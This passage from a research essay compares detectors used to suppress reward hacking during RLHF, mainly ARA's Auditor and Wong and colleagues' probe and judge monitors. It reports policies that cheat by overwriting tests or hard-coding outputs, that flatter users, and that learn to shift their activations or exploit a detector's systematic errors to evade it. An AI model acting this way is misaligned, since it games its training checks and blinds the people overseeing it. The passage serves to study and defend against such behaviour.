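Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor during RLHF because a changing reward could destabilise training. They argue this is safe because the Hacker has already tried harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would. But the ordinary policy also receives a higher reward when its Auditor score rises. In the worked example, the exploit with a reward of 3 would match the genuine response if the exploit's Auditor score rose from 0.21 to 0.73.

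No one appears to have replicated ARA or published a reply to its criticism of Adv-RM. The nearest independent test is Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalised it whenever a detector flagged a response. One detector was a language model judge and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, and most runs with either detector still ended in cheating.

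Accuracy before training did not reliably predict whether a detector would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate. Random errors give a policy nothing to learn, because the same trick fails on the next attempt. With 90% accuracy, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real detector makes the same mistake on similar responses, so a policy can learn to write those. An AUC of 0.82 measured before RLHF is therefore a poor predictor of how well the Auditor performs by the end.

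ARA avoids one of the problems found in the probe experiments. The probe read the policy's activations, and after the policy learned to cheat, it shifted those activations so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. ARA's Auditor reads the activations of a frozen reward model, which the policy can influence only through the text it writes. But the policy in the probe experiments first evaded detection by writing kinds of responses that the probe already misclassified, and ARA has no special protection against that.

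Another of their results supports ARA's approach. A probe trained on cheating responses from earlier runs in the same environment suppressed cheating much better than one trained on other data, including in runs with new seeds. ARA's Hacker supplies that kind of data before the policy starts training. However, the policies in the new runs still learned to lower the probe's scores, although cheating never became dominant.

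Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the detector affects the reward. Weak or rare penalties didn't stop the cheating. Strong penalties stopped it more often, but evading the detector also became a larger part of what the policy learned. At the highest weight, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into writing only incorrect answers. ARA's gate also acts in proportion to the detector's score, so a similar trade-off might appear as $\gamma$ rises. In the first version's tests, usefulness did peak at a $\gamma$ of 2 or 3.

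Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the policy from shifting its activations away from the probe. Some cheating still went undetected, and dropping responses didn't help with language model judges. More capable judges stayed more accurate during training, although all the judges had similar accuracy beforehand. Evasion also carried over to judges not used in training. When the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, that of three others fell by 30% to 34%, so a second judge provides only a limited check on a policy.

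Detectors worked well in some settings after changes that included a lower threshold for flagging. In a medical chat task where the policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved detectors lowered sycophancy by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without that incentive. In a biography-writing task, an improved judge suppressed invented facts, but an improved probe barely helped. These experiments used one small model and rewards with known loopholes, so they don't measure how often a policy would evade ARA's Auditor. Recording the Auditor's AUC at intervals during RLHF would be an easy way to check this.

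### What the detector needs

ARA requires access to the reward model's activations, whereas Adv-RM needs only its scores. Developers who train their own reward model have that access, but those who can use one only through an outside service do not, so they cannot use ARA. Each Auditor is also specific to one reward model. If developers retrain that model, its activations change and they have to retrain the Auditor too.

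The more serious requirement is a set of responses known to be good. The Auditor's genuine examples are chosen responses from the preference data that also pass a task-specific check against ground truth. Without this check, the Auditor could learn to treat flattery as genuine, because people often chose it. Such checks exist for questions with known answers and programs with tests, but not for most requests for advice. ARA therefore has information about quality that Adv-RM lacks, which may explain some of ARA's lead.

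A learned detector may be unnecessary where an exact check exists. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating always involves editing a file, so a program that compares the files before and after can trigger a penalty. The same check would work for the part of ARA's code gaming that tampers with tests, but it wouldn't catch a program that hard-codes the expected outputs.

Some detectors need no attacker. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) treats responses as likely exploits when they are outliers in the reward model's internal representation. Stopping RLHF when outliers appeared gave better policies than a KL penalty did, as judged by GPT-4. This takes little compute, but an unusual response isn't necessarily bad, and a flattering one may look ordinary. A simpler detector in the first ARA paper removed any response whose reward was more than two standard deviations above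 average. It lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 55.1%, but helpfulness fell from 76.8 to 50.3, presumably because many of the highest-scoring responses were good.

Other detectors from 2026 use different signals. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reads the activations of the model writing the response, which could reveal an exploit before the response is finished. If developers used such a detector to set rewards, the policy could learn to shift its activations, as happened with Wong and colleagues' probe. *IR$^3$* (2026), from the same research group as ARA, reconstructs the reward that a trained policy seems to be following and separates it into clean and exploitative parts. Developers can then fine-tune the policy on the clean part alone or subtract the exploitative part as a penalty. This repairs a policy that has already learned an exploit,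 whereas ARA tries to prevent the policy from learning one.

Developers can use both retraining and detection. They could first retrain the reward model on the attacker's clearest successes, such as gibberish and repeated prompts, then train an Auditor on the new model's activations to catch flattery and cheating. Each method would handle the exploits it was designed for, and the Auditor's mistakes would matter less if the reward model no longer overrated the worst responses. Neither team has reported trying this.
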